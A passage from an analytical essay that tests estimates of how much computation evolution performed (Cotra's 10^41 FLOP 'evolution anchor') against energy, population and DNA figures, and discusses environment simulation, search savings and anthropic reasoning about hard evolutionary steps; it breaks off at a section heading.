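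The factor could be a deliberate allowance for sunlight that never reaches a nervous system, or the calculation could have accidentally omitted a billion years. An allowance that large would be far too big, because it would leave 1.7 × 10^8 watts for all the nervous systems on Earth. The brains of the eight billion people alive today use nearly a thousand times that much.

The authors posted their summary during an event for unfinished drafts and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. One commenter thought the approach would be an important robustness check on Cotra's figure if it worked roughly as outlined. It doesn't yet provide that check, because the published bounds are close to 10^41 only because of the unexplained factor. Dividing by 1,000 to account for the share of sunlight that photosynthesis captures would be more defensible, and would lower the 2 × 10^47 FLOP figure to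 2 × 10^44, which is within the range implied by Erdil's corrections.

### Whether plants could feed that many nervous systems

Energy is more useful for checking Cotra's numbers. Her 10^21 worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total. At the human brain's efficiency, that takes 2 × 10^11 watts, or about 0.2% of the 10^14 watts that plants and other photosynthetic organisms capture, so her estimate is well within the available energy.

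It also looks reasonable for a single worm. Winfield gives the energy use of a one-milligram organism as 0.004 joules an hour. A nematode weighs about a microgram, a thousandth as much. Energy use in multicellular animals scales roughly as body mass to the power of 3/4, so the worm should use about 6 × 10^-9 watts. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s would take 2 × 10^-10 watts, or about 3% of that. This share is quite believable for a nervous system, given that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

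This test supports Cotra's estimate of the amount of nervous tissue, which is equivalent to about ten billion human brains, but it provides no evidence about the number of FLOP in a synaptic signal. If matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, a brain would also be getting a million times as many FLOP from each joule. The FLOP/s for Cotra's worms would rise by the same factor, and they would still need 2 × 10^11 watts.

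Shulman and Bostrom's allowance of 10^25 neurons does worse on the same test. If each neuron used as much energy as a human one, together they would need about 2 × 10^15 watts, more than 20 times what photosynthesis captures. Neurons in small animals must use less than that, since a nematode's 300 neurons would use ten times as much energy as the whole animal if they ran at the human rate. But the world's plants could support 10^25 neurons only if each used less than a twentieth as much energy as a human neuron, even if no energy went to muscles, guts or the plants themselves.

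Energy also gives an upper limit on the computation done by nervous systems, which is tighter than Erdil's and easier to follow than Ahuja and Schmidt's. If all the energy that photosynthesis captured over a billion years had powered brains as efficient as ours, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^44 FLOP. The real total must be well below this, assuming that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that other animals' nervous systems are no more efficient.

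Winfield estimated the energy, rather than the FLOP, that nature used to evolve humans, because he wanted to challenge the idea that artificial evolution would soon produce human-level AI. His estimate depends heavily on which organisms are counted. For an upper bound, he added up all the energy that photosynthesis has captured on land and at sea over more than three billion years, and got 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. For a lower bound, he counted only the direct ancestors of humans, in seven stages from single cells to hominids. He multiplied the energy each individual used before reproducing by guesses at the population and the number of generations.

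This came to about 8,000 exajoules, though the inputs Winfield lists multiply to only about 800. He used very small populations, with 1,000 individuals for the primate and hominid stages. He left out the plants and insects that human ancestors ate or otherwise depended on, and he concluded that nobody can know how much of Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve. His two bounds differ by a factor of nearly a billion as printed, or seven billion with the multiplication corrected.

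### Counting creatures

An older approach is to count the creatures that have contributed to evolution, treating each as one attempt. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum put the number between 10^30 and 10^40. Much of the uncertainty is about whether to count microbes.

Animals alone bring the count to about the bottom of the range. If there have always been 10^21 nematodes, with between one and ten generations a year, then between 6 × 10^29 and 6 × 10^30 have lived over 600 million years. Microbes push the count much higher, with about 5 × 10^30 alive today. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* estimates that if microbial mats once covered all the land, they would have produced between 7 × 10^25 and 10^28 cell divisions a day. Over a billion years, that would be 10^37 to 10^39 divisions.

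To compare a count of creatures with Cotra's total, we have to multiply it by the computation an average creature performs in its lifetime. A worm that runs at 10^4 FLOP/s and lives for four months performs about 10^11 FLOP, so 10^30 such worms would perform 10^41 FLOP. The extra billions of creatures in the upper part of Baum's range are bacteria, which have no neurons, so they add nothing under Cotra's method.

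Baum was more interested in how small the result of this search is. Palermo (2020) explains in a blog post on Baum's argument that simulating one creature's life takes many orders of magnitude more computation than counting it as a single trial, yet the product of the search fits into a genome. Baum thinks this compression is why minds generalise so well, because a short program that copes with so many situations must have captured something about how the world works.

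### Operations on DNA and proteins

An estimate can include bacteria by counting operations inside cells. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, estimated that Earth's DNA totals 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Plants have about two-thirds of it, prokaryotes have most of the rest, and animals have less than 1%. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, a process called transcription, at around 30 letters a second. Transcribing all of Earth's DNA at once would amount to about 10^39 operations per second.

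Landenmark and colleagues knew that most DNA is idle at any given moment, but had no reliable figure for how much. The energy supply limits how much can be active. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) uses a figure of about 10^-19 joules per operation, based on measurements of the energy needed to build proteins. At that rate, 10^39 operations per second would take 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the power the Earth's surface absorbs from the sun.

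Scharf and Witkowski then looked at individual cells. Microbes in energy-poor places, such as the deep sea floor, live on between 10^-20 and 10^-18 watts each, while transcribing a whole genome at once would take about 10^-11 watts. They concluded that at most one part in ten million of the world's DNA is in use at any moment, and perhaps only one part in a billion. This lowers the rate to less than 10^30 to 10^32 operations per second.

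Kempes and colleagues got similar rates for two other processes. They estimated that every second the biosphere copies 2.5 × 10^29 letters of DNA and, assuming bacteria grow very slowly, adds about 2 × 10^30 amino acids to proteins. Life is between three and four billion years old, or about 10^17 seconds. If the rates have always been roughly what they are now, cells have performed between 10^46 and 10^49 of these operations.

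That is up to a hundred million times Cotra's total for nervous systems. The same planet's energy supply can support it because attaching one molecule to a chain takes only about 10^-19 joules, some 200,000 times less than a FLOP in a human brain. Each attachment also achieves less than a FLOP, since choosing one of four letters settles only two bits, while a FLOP adds or multiplies two numbers that each have several digits.

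### How much selection can write into a genome

All of these figures measure activity, most of which leaves no trace in later generations. Information theory offers a way to estimate how much does. David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) analyses a simple model in which parents have twice as many children as can survive and the fitter half live to reproduce. Discarding half of the candidates gives the species about one bit of information about what works in its environment.

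In this model, the limit for organisms that reproduce without sex is about one bit per generation. Sex brings good genes from different parents together in one child, which raises the limit to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. A human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, so the limit for people would be about 80,000 bits per generation.

Winfield's table gives about 1.3 billion generations between the first multicellular animals and modern humans. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 1.3 × 10^9 bits to the genome, about a fifth of its capacity. At the higher rate, it could have filled the genome thousands of times over, so the size of the genome would be the tighter limit. Even if every letter of the genome is meaningful, the inherited result of evolution is no more than 6 × 10^9 bits, which would fit on a DVD.

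### Why the totals are so far apart

| Quantity | Rough total |
|---|---|
| Information a human genome can hold | 6 × 10^9 bits |
| Creatures that have lived (Baum) | 10^30 to 10^40 |
| Operations in nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 FLOP |
| Ceiling if brains had used all the energy from photosynthesis | 1.5 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Ceiling from absorbed sunlight (Erdil) | 10^45 FLOP |
| Operations on DNA, RNA and proteins | 10^46 to 10^49 steps |

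Better data would narrow some of these ranges, but the rows would still differ because they measure different things in different units. Several of them could be exactly right at once. For example, Earth could have had 10^31 animals whose neurons performed 10^41 FLOP while cells carried out 10^48 chemical steps, and all of this could have produced only a few billion bits of inherited information.

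None of these estimates is obviously the right measure of evolution's computation. The count of molecular operations covers the most organisms, but much of that activity is upkeep. Kempes and colleagues found that most protein-building in the smallest bacteria replaces damaged proteins, a task with no equivalent in training a neural network. Nervous systems are a more natural comparison, since training also involves running a network repeatedly to see how well it does. But someone looking only at biology wouldn't have thought of that reason, because it depends on how engineers happen to build AI.

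The measures also respond differently to population. Cotra's total is proportional to the number of worms, so a hundredfold error in that number would change the evolution anchor by a factor of 100. In MacKay's model, the limit on what a species can learn doesn't depend on population size, only on the share of offspring that survive and whether the species reproduces sexually. Larger populations do help evolution in other ways, for instance by producing rare useful mutations sooner.

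## What a rerun of evolution would add and what it could leave out

Simulating evolution until it produced intelligence could take far more or far fewer operations than nervous systems performed in the past. A programmer would have to compute the soil, weather, food and predators that real animals already had around them, but could skip much of what natural selection did. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the evolution anchor don't make clear which of the two totals they are trying to estimate, although the choice affects what they should count.

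Erdil offered 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper limit on the computation that sunlight could have supported, but this limit doesn't apply to the computation a rerun would need. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself uses. A simulated Earth might therefore need more energy than the real one receives.

### The world around the neurons

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that Cotra's estimate left out the animals' surroundings. A neuron's activity depends on the signals that reach it, and many of those start outside the body. To simulate how a worm's neurons fire, a program must also work out what the worm is touching and which chemicals are nearby. Sempere gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, whose training required keeping track of the board as well as running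 the network.

The omission mattered to Sempere because he found the idea of a rerun persuasive. He thought that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people, but only if the total included everything a rerun needs. He expected a small effect for most readers, and suggested they change their forecasts by 0.1% to 10%.

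A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate, but Sempere didn't know how elaborate a simulated world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. His low-end example was the block-building game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of the recommended processor and graphics card. His high-end example was an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere. For comparison, he cited a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

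Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation such simulations would add over a billion years. They based the atmosphere estimate on an older and slower machine, Japan's Earth Simulator, which had a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere, again treating a billion years as 10^16 seconds. With the correct number of seconds, the results are about 1.6 × 10^28 and 1.3 × 10^30.

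The figure for the atmosphere is still too high, because the Earth Simulator needed only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of weather. At about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, a billion years would take 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, almost the same as the figure for Minecraft. Even Sempere's faster machine, running for a billion years, would perform 2 × 10^33 FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of Cotra's 10^41.

These additions are negligible, but each covers the computation for only one world. One Minecraft computer serves one player, and a global weather model divides the air into boxes kilometres wide, which are too large to simulate a worm's search for bacteria.

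### One world or 10^21 of them

To see how much this matters, we can add a term to Cotra's formula:

total FLOP = duration × population × (brain FLOP/s per animal + environment FLOP/s per animal)

Cotra's calculation sets the computation for simulating the environment to zero. If all 10^21 worms share one Minecraft world, each worm's share of that computation is 5 × 10^-10 FLOP/s, which is negligible compared with the 10^4 FLOP/s for its brain. But if each worm needs its own world, the environment takes 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, or 50 million times as much as the brain. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is then 10^16 × 10^21 × 5 × 10^11, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

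| Environment | FLOP/s per worm | Total FLOP, with brains |
|---|---|---|
| None (Cotra) | 0 | 10^41 |
| One Minecraft world for all worms | 5 × 10^-10 | 10^41 |
| One for every 50 million worms | 10^4 | 2 × 10^41 |
| One for each worm | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^23 | 10^60 |

Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, suggested a scale for judging such errors. An extra 10% would be within the model's precision, an environment that took as much computation as the brains would be a concern, a factor of 10 would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. On that scale, simulating a separate world for each worm is much closer to a disaster than to a mistake.

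How much the environment adds depends heavily on the choice of animal. A human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does 2,000 times as much computation as Minecraft, so simulating a private world for every person would add only 0.05%. The environment can account for most of Cotra's total because she calculated it from animals with tiny brains.

A commenter on Sempere's post estimated how detailed a shared world could be. Cotra's worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total, so adding an environment that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would still leave a total that rounds to 10^25. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, the environment would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or roughly one high-end graphics card for each 10-by-10-metre square. This is somewhat more than Minecraft needs, but each square would hold about 200 million worms, leaving only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If only human-sized creatures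 needed detailed surroundings, as the commenter preferred to assume, the same amount of computation could give each of ten billion of them 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic scenery.

Sempere doubted that anyone could divide a world so neatly, since animals and objects cross the boundaries and the whole has to stay consistent. He worried more about how long the operations would take than about how many there were, because a simulation with many interacting parts is hard to split among machines. The commenter answered that time doesn't matter in a thought experiment about whether the computation would work. Sempere replied that in that case the amount of available compute no longer predicts when anyone could run it. This seems right, and it limits how useful any rerun figure is for forecasting, since a computer that can perform 10^41 FLOP in a year might still need decades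 to run a 10^41 FLOP simulation that is hard to split up.

A private Minecraft world is probably a poor model of the environment a worm needs. More than nine-tenths of the 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s comes from the graphics card, which draws pictures for a human player, while most nematodes have no eyes. Simulating a few chemical gradients and some obstacles would take far less computation. If the detailed chemistry of the soil affects which worms survive, simulating it could take far more.

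### Simulating every atom

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger Meandering Moose argued for the most detailed simulation. When a person learns, the brain's own activity improves its state, so counting only the brain's operations makes sense for the lifetime anchor. Evolution improves DNA instead. What an animal learns dies with it, and its neurons affect the next generation only by changing how many offspring it leaves. Its heart, its gut and the weather also affect that number. Meandering Moose therefore saw no reason to treat neurons as special and, because DNA is a molecule, proposed simulating everything at the level of molecules.

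The calculation multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, then by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment, which gives 10^44 atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP, or 10^19 times Cotra's figure. The post states 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but neither number follows from its factors, and Ahuja and Schmidt call the 10^70 a probable typo.

The factor of 10^6 is an unexplained guess. It allows about a gram of matter for each worm, a million times the worm's own weight. One FLOP per atom per second is certainly too low, as the post acknowledges, because every atom continuously affects its neighbours. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, so simulating one second takes about 10^15 steps. Even one FLOP per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP.

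Meandering Moose is right that selection acts on whole organisms, but a simulation doesn't necessarily have to include their atoms. The heart affects survival mainly through the blood it pumps, and a program can represent that with a few numbers. The post accepts that simulating cells might be enough, but also that a simulation might have to go below atoms to the quantum level. The post concludes that a rerun in this much detail is essentially impossible with present kinds of computer, but that engineers have little reason to attempt one because they already have human brains to learn from.

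### Whether a simple world would do

Elsewhere in her report, Cotra assumed that most of the computation in training goes to running the model rather than simulating its environment. This is clearly true for a model that learns from text, since its environment is text that already exists. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments could take little computation to simulate and still be rich enough to support very intelligent agents. For video games, she believed that the agent and the game engine use roughly equal amounts of computation. If that held for a rerun of evolution, simulating the environment would only double the total. She called all this likely but said she wasn't confident.

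One commenter on Sempere's post found this defence much less convincing for the evolution anchor than for the lifetime and neural network anchors, which assume training environments like today's. Another replied that the evolution anchor might correspond to an AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. That is closer to Cotra's hypothesis than simulating a planet would be, because she was estimating how much search it takes to find a capable mind. Yagudin was unsure whether she had meant a simulation of evolution at all. Sempere's objection is therefore much stronger against people who quote 10^41 FLOP as the compute needed to rerun evolution than against Cotra's own use of the number.

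An agent in a game can try something and see what happens, but recorded data shows only what somebody else did. To offer the same opportunity, a recording would have to include the world's response to every choice the agent might make. AlphaGo started by imitating expert players and improved further by playing against itself, and its successor learned without the expert games. Go shows that an interactive environment can take very little compute to run, though nobody would expect an agent trained only on Go to develop general intelligence.

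Shulman and Bostrom also expected that a simple environment would be enough. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas nature often rewarded quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. They considered using robots in the real world to avoid simulating a realistic environment, but rejected the idea. The robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild, and because they would evolve in real time, important steps might take millions of years.

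There is little evidence about how rich the world has to be. *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that would themselves produce general AI, listed generating effective learning environments as one of three essential parts and noted that researchers had done little work on it. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard team's artificial agents, which had to survive in a virtual environment without being given a goal. Behaviours such as gathering resources from far away depended on rich sensory input and on large, stable environments. This is some reason to doubt that a very small or bare world would be enough to produce human intelligence, though foraging is a much simpler ability.

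Sempere suggested finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first part before giving up. One idea was to include only as much detail as human senses can perceive, but that leaves out microbes, which have strongly influenced human evolution. They also realised that a smaller world would hold a smaller population, so they would have to guess how small a population could still produce intelligence. That guess would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was to base the estimate on what evolution had needed.

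Better engineering could reduce the computation needed to simulate the environment. For example, the simulation could use a smaller planet with more habitable land and concentrate its computation where the animals are. The commenter who proposed one graphics card per square guessed that improvements to the whole evolutionary simulation could cut the computation by six orders of magnitude. Another participant pointed out that Cotra's forecast of future reductions extrapolates progress in machine learning algorithms, and that there is no reason to expect the computation needed for simulated physics to fall at the same rate. In that case, a rerun would become feasible later than her projections imply, even if her starting figure were right.

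### Bodies and the space of possible brains

Jennifer Lin made a broader criticism in an April 2022 review of the bio anchors report. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin names three things that a rerun needs besides the neurons' own operations: a complex environment like the Earth's, a set of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and a way of connecting each brain to its surroundings. The connection would require at least a rough simulation of a body, with senses that respond to the world and muscles or limbs that act on it. Lin thought virtual reality was already good enough that the environment wouldn't hold up progress, but that running it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, though she gave no figure.

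Lin's point about brain designs is harder to express in FLOP. An evolutionary program can only find designs that its programmers have given it a way to represent. In natural evolution, DNA could already specify a human brain before any animal had one. Lin doubts that anyone knows how to represent a comparable range of designs in a program. Brains have much more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards, and more complicated rules for how their activity changes from moment to moment. Their structure can also change during an animal's life, while a typical artificial network keeps the structure its designers chose.

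If the set of possible designs is too narrow, it may contain nothing intelligent, and if it is too wide, the search may never reach the intelligent designs. Lin suggested estimating the size of the set and then how long various search methods would take to go through it, with an exhaustive search as the upper limit. That limit is too high to be useful in practice, because there are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences as long as the human genome, while Baum estimated that at most 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Evolution must have reached the human brain after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and how much computation a rerun would need depends on whether a programmer's representation would allow the same shortcuts.

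A reply under Lin's post attributed the disagreement to intuition. The commenter supposed that Lin saw about a 50% chance that the brain depends on some special architecture that neither current methods nor an imitation of evolution would find, even with 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's figure would be more like 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% was generous, given the progress of AI and what people know about the brain. Progress since then has supported the more optimistic view of artificial networks. It doesn't resolve Lin's doubt about evolutionary search, because people chose those networks' architectures instead of finding them by evolution.

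### What engineers could skip

The considerations so far would either leave the computation needed for a rerun unchanged or increase it. Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why it could be much lower, beginning with the fact that natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, whether or not it makes the animal more intelligent. A more powerful brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of intelligence. In very dangerous surroundings, animals tend to die before they get much use out of what they have learned. All this slows the spread of improvements to intelligence and so delays later improvements that build on them. An engineer could instead keep the candidates that did best on tests of reasoning.

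Much of natural selection's work was on traits that have nothing to do with thinking. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other. Evolution also had to produce the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers don't need because computers run on electricity. Cotra's total already leaves out the work of producing those molecules, since she counted only what neurons do, starting with the earliest ones. But her 10^41 FLOP includes everything worms' nervous systems computed while disease determined which worms survived.

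Natural selection also doesn't use the effects of past mutations to predict those of similar ones, and mutations that have always been lethal keep appearing. A program could learn which kinds of change are worth trying. But avoiding lethal mutations might save less computation than expected, because many of them kill the embryo before it has a working nervous system and so account for very few of the operations in Cotra's total.

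Species can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve even though a very different design would be better. Engineers might notice this and widen the search for a while, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests so that there is always a small improvement to reward.

Good mutations spread slowly as well. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a formula for the average number of generations that a useful gene takes to reach everyone in a population:

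generations = 2 × ln(N) / s

In a population of a million, a gene whose carriers leave 1% more offspring than others needs 2,763 generations to spread to everyone. A programmer could copy it into every simulated animal at once. This shortcut wouldn't make the whole search 2,763 times faster, because many genes can spread at the same time, and the programmer would still have to find out which genes were useful.

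Cotra mentions two more inefficiencies. The number of worms depends on how many the soil can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Luck also affects which animals survive, which makes good designs hard to tell from bad ones. An artificial test could measure the desired ability more cleanly. Shulman and Bostrom add that such a test needn't last a lifetime. If an hour of simulated life were enough to compare two worms, the test would take about 1/3,000 of the computation needed to simulate their full four-month lives.

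### Five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings could plausibly reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether it would be "5 or 10 or 25".

The highest of these, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude, is hard to believe. Their estimate of 10^25 neurons running for a billion years comes to 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. Dividing that by 10^25 leaves enough to run one human brain for about four days, however much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. The program would have to find a human-level mind and confirm that it was intelligent using only that much computation. If the successful candidate needed as many neurons as a person has and had to run for 32 years, the saving could be at most about 21 orders of magnitude, even if the search itself used no computation. A larger saving is possible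 only if the evolved mind needs far fewer neurons than a human brain or far less time to learn.

Even without the most extreme case, the uncertainty about how much computation a rerun could save is much larger than the uncertainty in the count of nervous systems. Cotra's total ranges from 10^39 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP when all her inputs are set to their lowest or highest plausible values. Saving five orders of magnitude would reduce a rerun from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, which is far beyond any existing computer, while saving 15 would reduce it to 10^26, about as much as a large training run uses today. Counting nematodes more accurately wouldn't show which is closer to the truth. Simulating the environment could add anything from almost nothing to seven orders of magnitude or more to the total.

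Cotra did not adjust her total because she assumed the savings would roughly offset what she had omitted. They might, but the size of the savings is so uncertain that the assumption is only a convenient way to get a single number. The figure of 10^41 FLOP could be a good estimate of what nervous systems computed and still be off by a factor of a trillion as an estimate of the computation a rerun would need.

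Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that brute force would work only if clever search reduced the computation enough, perhaps by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They had no estimate showing that it could, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which still assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If that assumption is false, a programmer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets before one produced intelligence.

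## The correction for luck

Shulman and Bostrom compare their assumption that intelligence was non-hard for evolution with an extreme alternative. If intelligence is easy to evolve, most planets with life end up with something like people. In the hard case, workable designs are so rare and isolated that evolution reaches one on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, the inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would see that evolution had produced them, and nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failures. This observation selection effect could make Earth's history a very misleading guide to how hard intelligence is to evolve.

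It could also make the evolution anchor far too low. Suppose a programmer simulates one planet after another, starting from scratch each time, and a fraction p of planets produce intelligence. On average this takes 1/p attempts:

expected total = total for one planet / p

If most planets succeed, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP hardly changes. If only one in 10^1000 does, it becomes 10^1041.

The problem affects only intelligence and whatever intelligence depends on. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet without it.

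### Two rules for reasoning about luck

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

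| Odds of heads to tails | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 1 : 1 | 1 : 100 |
| After you see it | 100 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

With SSA, you start at even odds, since the coin is fair. If it landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Your room number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101. With SIA, you start at 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number then cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

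In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under SSA, our existence therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis. Other features of Earth can still be informative. If echolocation occurs on either 1% or 100% of comparable inhabited planets, finding it here raises the odds of the higher figure against the lower one by a factor of 100.

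SIA gives a very different answer. The easy case produces 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours, so our existence favours it by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that no realistic evidence could outweigh this. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case was false. SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but it effectively rules out a correction like 10^1000.

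Many people would consider that a reason to distrust SIA, since it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Another strange consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids this. They multiply the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of being that observer out of everyone who exists. A larger population raises the first and lowers the second, so its size cancels out. If there are N suitable sites for life, and observers arise at each with probability q, the support that our existence gives to a value of q is proportional to

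1 − (1 − q)^N

This is the chance that at least one site produces observers. It is close to 1 when q is well above 1/N and close to 0 when q is well below it. With a million sites, our existence is evidence against a q much lower than one in a million, but it doesn't help us tell one in a thousand from near certainty. In a big enough universe, our existence wouldn't be evidence against even a q of one in 10^1000.

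Some researchers think that our existence shows more than this. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection by Whitmire about the origin of life, which would also apply to intelligence. The usual argument gives life on Earth a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, because we already know it happened. Whitmire answers that scientists routinely test theories against known facts by asking how probable each theory would have made those facts beforehand. By that test, life on Earth favours the hypothesis that life starts easily, which would have made it more probable. This would be convincing if somebody had picked out Earth in advance, but we are asking about Earth only because we evolved here, and the inhabitants of any other lucky planet would be asking about theirs.

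### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Without SIA, the case that intelligence is easy to evolve has to rest on features of Earth's history that weren't necessary for us to exist, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Our own ancestors' intelligence can't support that case, because we wouldn't exist without it.

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and nematodes also descend from it. Octopuses later developed large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, with no prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

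Several branches of evolution got from the worm to this level, which would be surprising if it took extraordinary luck. This is strong evidence against a hard step in that stretch of evolution, which also accounts for most of the neurons in Cotra's total.

It tells us less about the stretches before and after. As far as anyone knows, nervous systems evolved only once, and every animal on the list inherited them. The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some similar feature of that ancestor's nerve cells could have made large brains possible, and it could have taken a lot of luck to evolve. Engineers can already simulate neurons, so this luck would matter to them only if their models leave out whatever made real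 neurons so useful.

No octopus, crow or elephant has reached human intelligence. Their brains may use methods that can't be extended that far, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards doing anything else. Or humans may have got there first and kept other species from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, so the lack of a second technological species on Earth isn't strong evidence that the last stage, from animal to human intelligence, was hard.

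### Why hard steps should be evenly spaced

The dates of evolutionary events also remain at least partly informative despite the selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter used them in 1983 to argue that intelligence is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning before criticising it.

Carter compared the average time that intelligence would take to evolve, if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely, with the time that Earth actually stays habitable. He saw no reason for the two to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) supports this kind of assumption with unrelated examples, such as radioactive half-lives, of which only 38 out of about 3,000 are within a factor of ten of one year. So the average time for intelligence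 is probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. But Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have only about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Carter's argument therefore suggests that the average time is much longer than the habitable period, in which case most planets like Earth would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved.

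Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, which are necessary transitions that usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The dates of such steps reveal almost nothing about how hard they were. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but we look only at people who finish in time. In one successful run, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the fifth took only slightly longer than the third despite being a hundred times as hard.

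This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is about equally likely to open in any minute of a single hour. The same is true of a lock that takes a million years. If we know that it opened within the hour, we learn nothing about which of the two it was. Several hard steps in a row behave like points dropped at random on a timeline. If n points fall on a habitable period of length T, they divide it into n + 1 gaps, counting the one after the last point, and all the gaps have the same average length:

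average gap = T / (n + 1)

Earth's remaining 1.1 billion years are one of these gaps. Dividing the total, 5.6 billion years, by 1.1 billion gives about five gaps, with about four hard steps between them.

The time left also limits how many hard steps there could have been. The chance that n random points all fall within the first 80% of the period is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21%, Hanson's figure, and Shulman takes seven as a reasonable maximum. Seven isn't a sharp limit, but 20 steps would give only 1%, and 100 steps about one in five billion. Carter originally proposed one or two steps, when he thought Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning steadily, and updated this in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

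The model also weakens a popular argument that the origin of life was easy, which is based on life seeming to have appeared within about half a billion years of Earth's formation. Life had to start early enough for observers to evolve, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early date is compatible with life being very rare.

### Whether there were any hard steps

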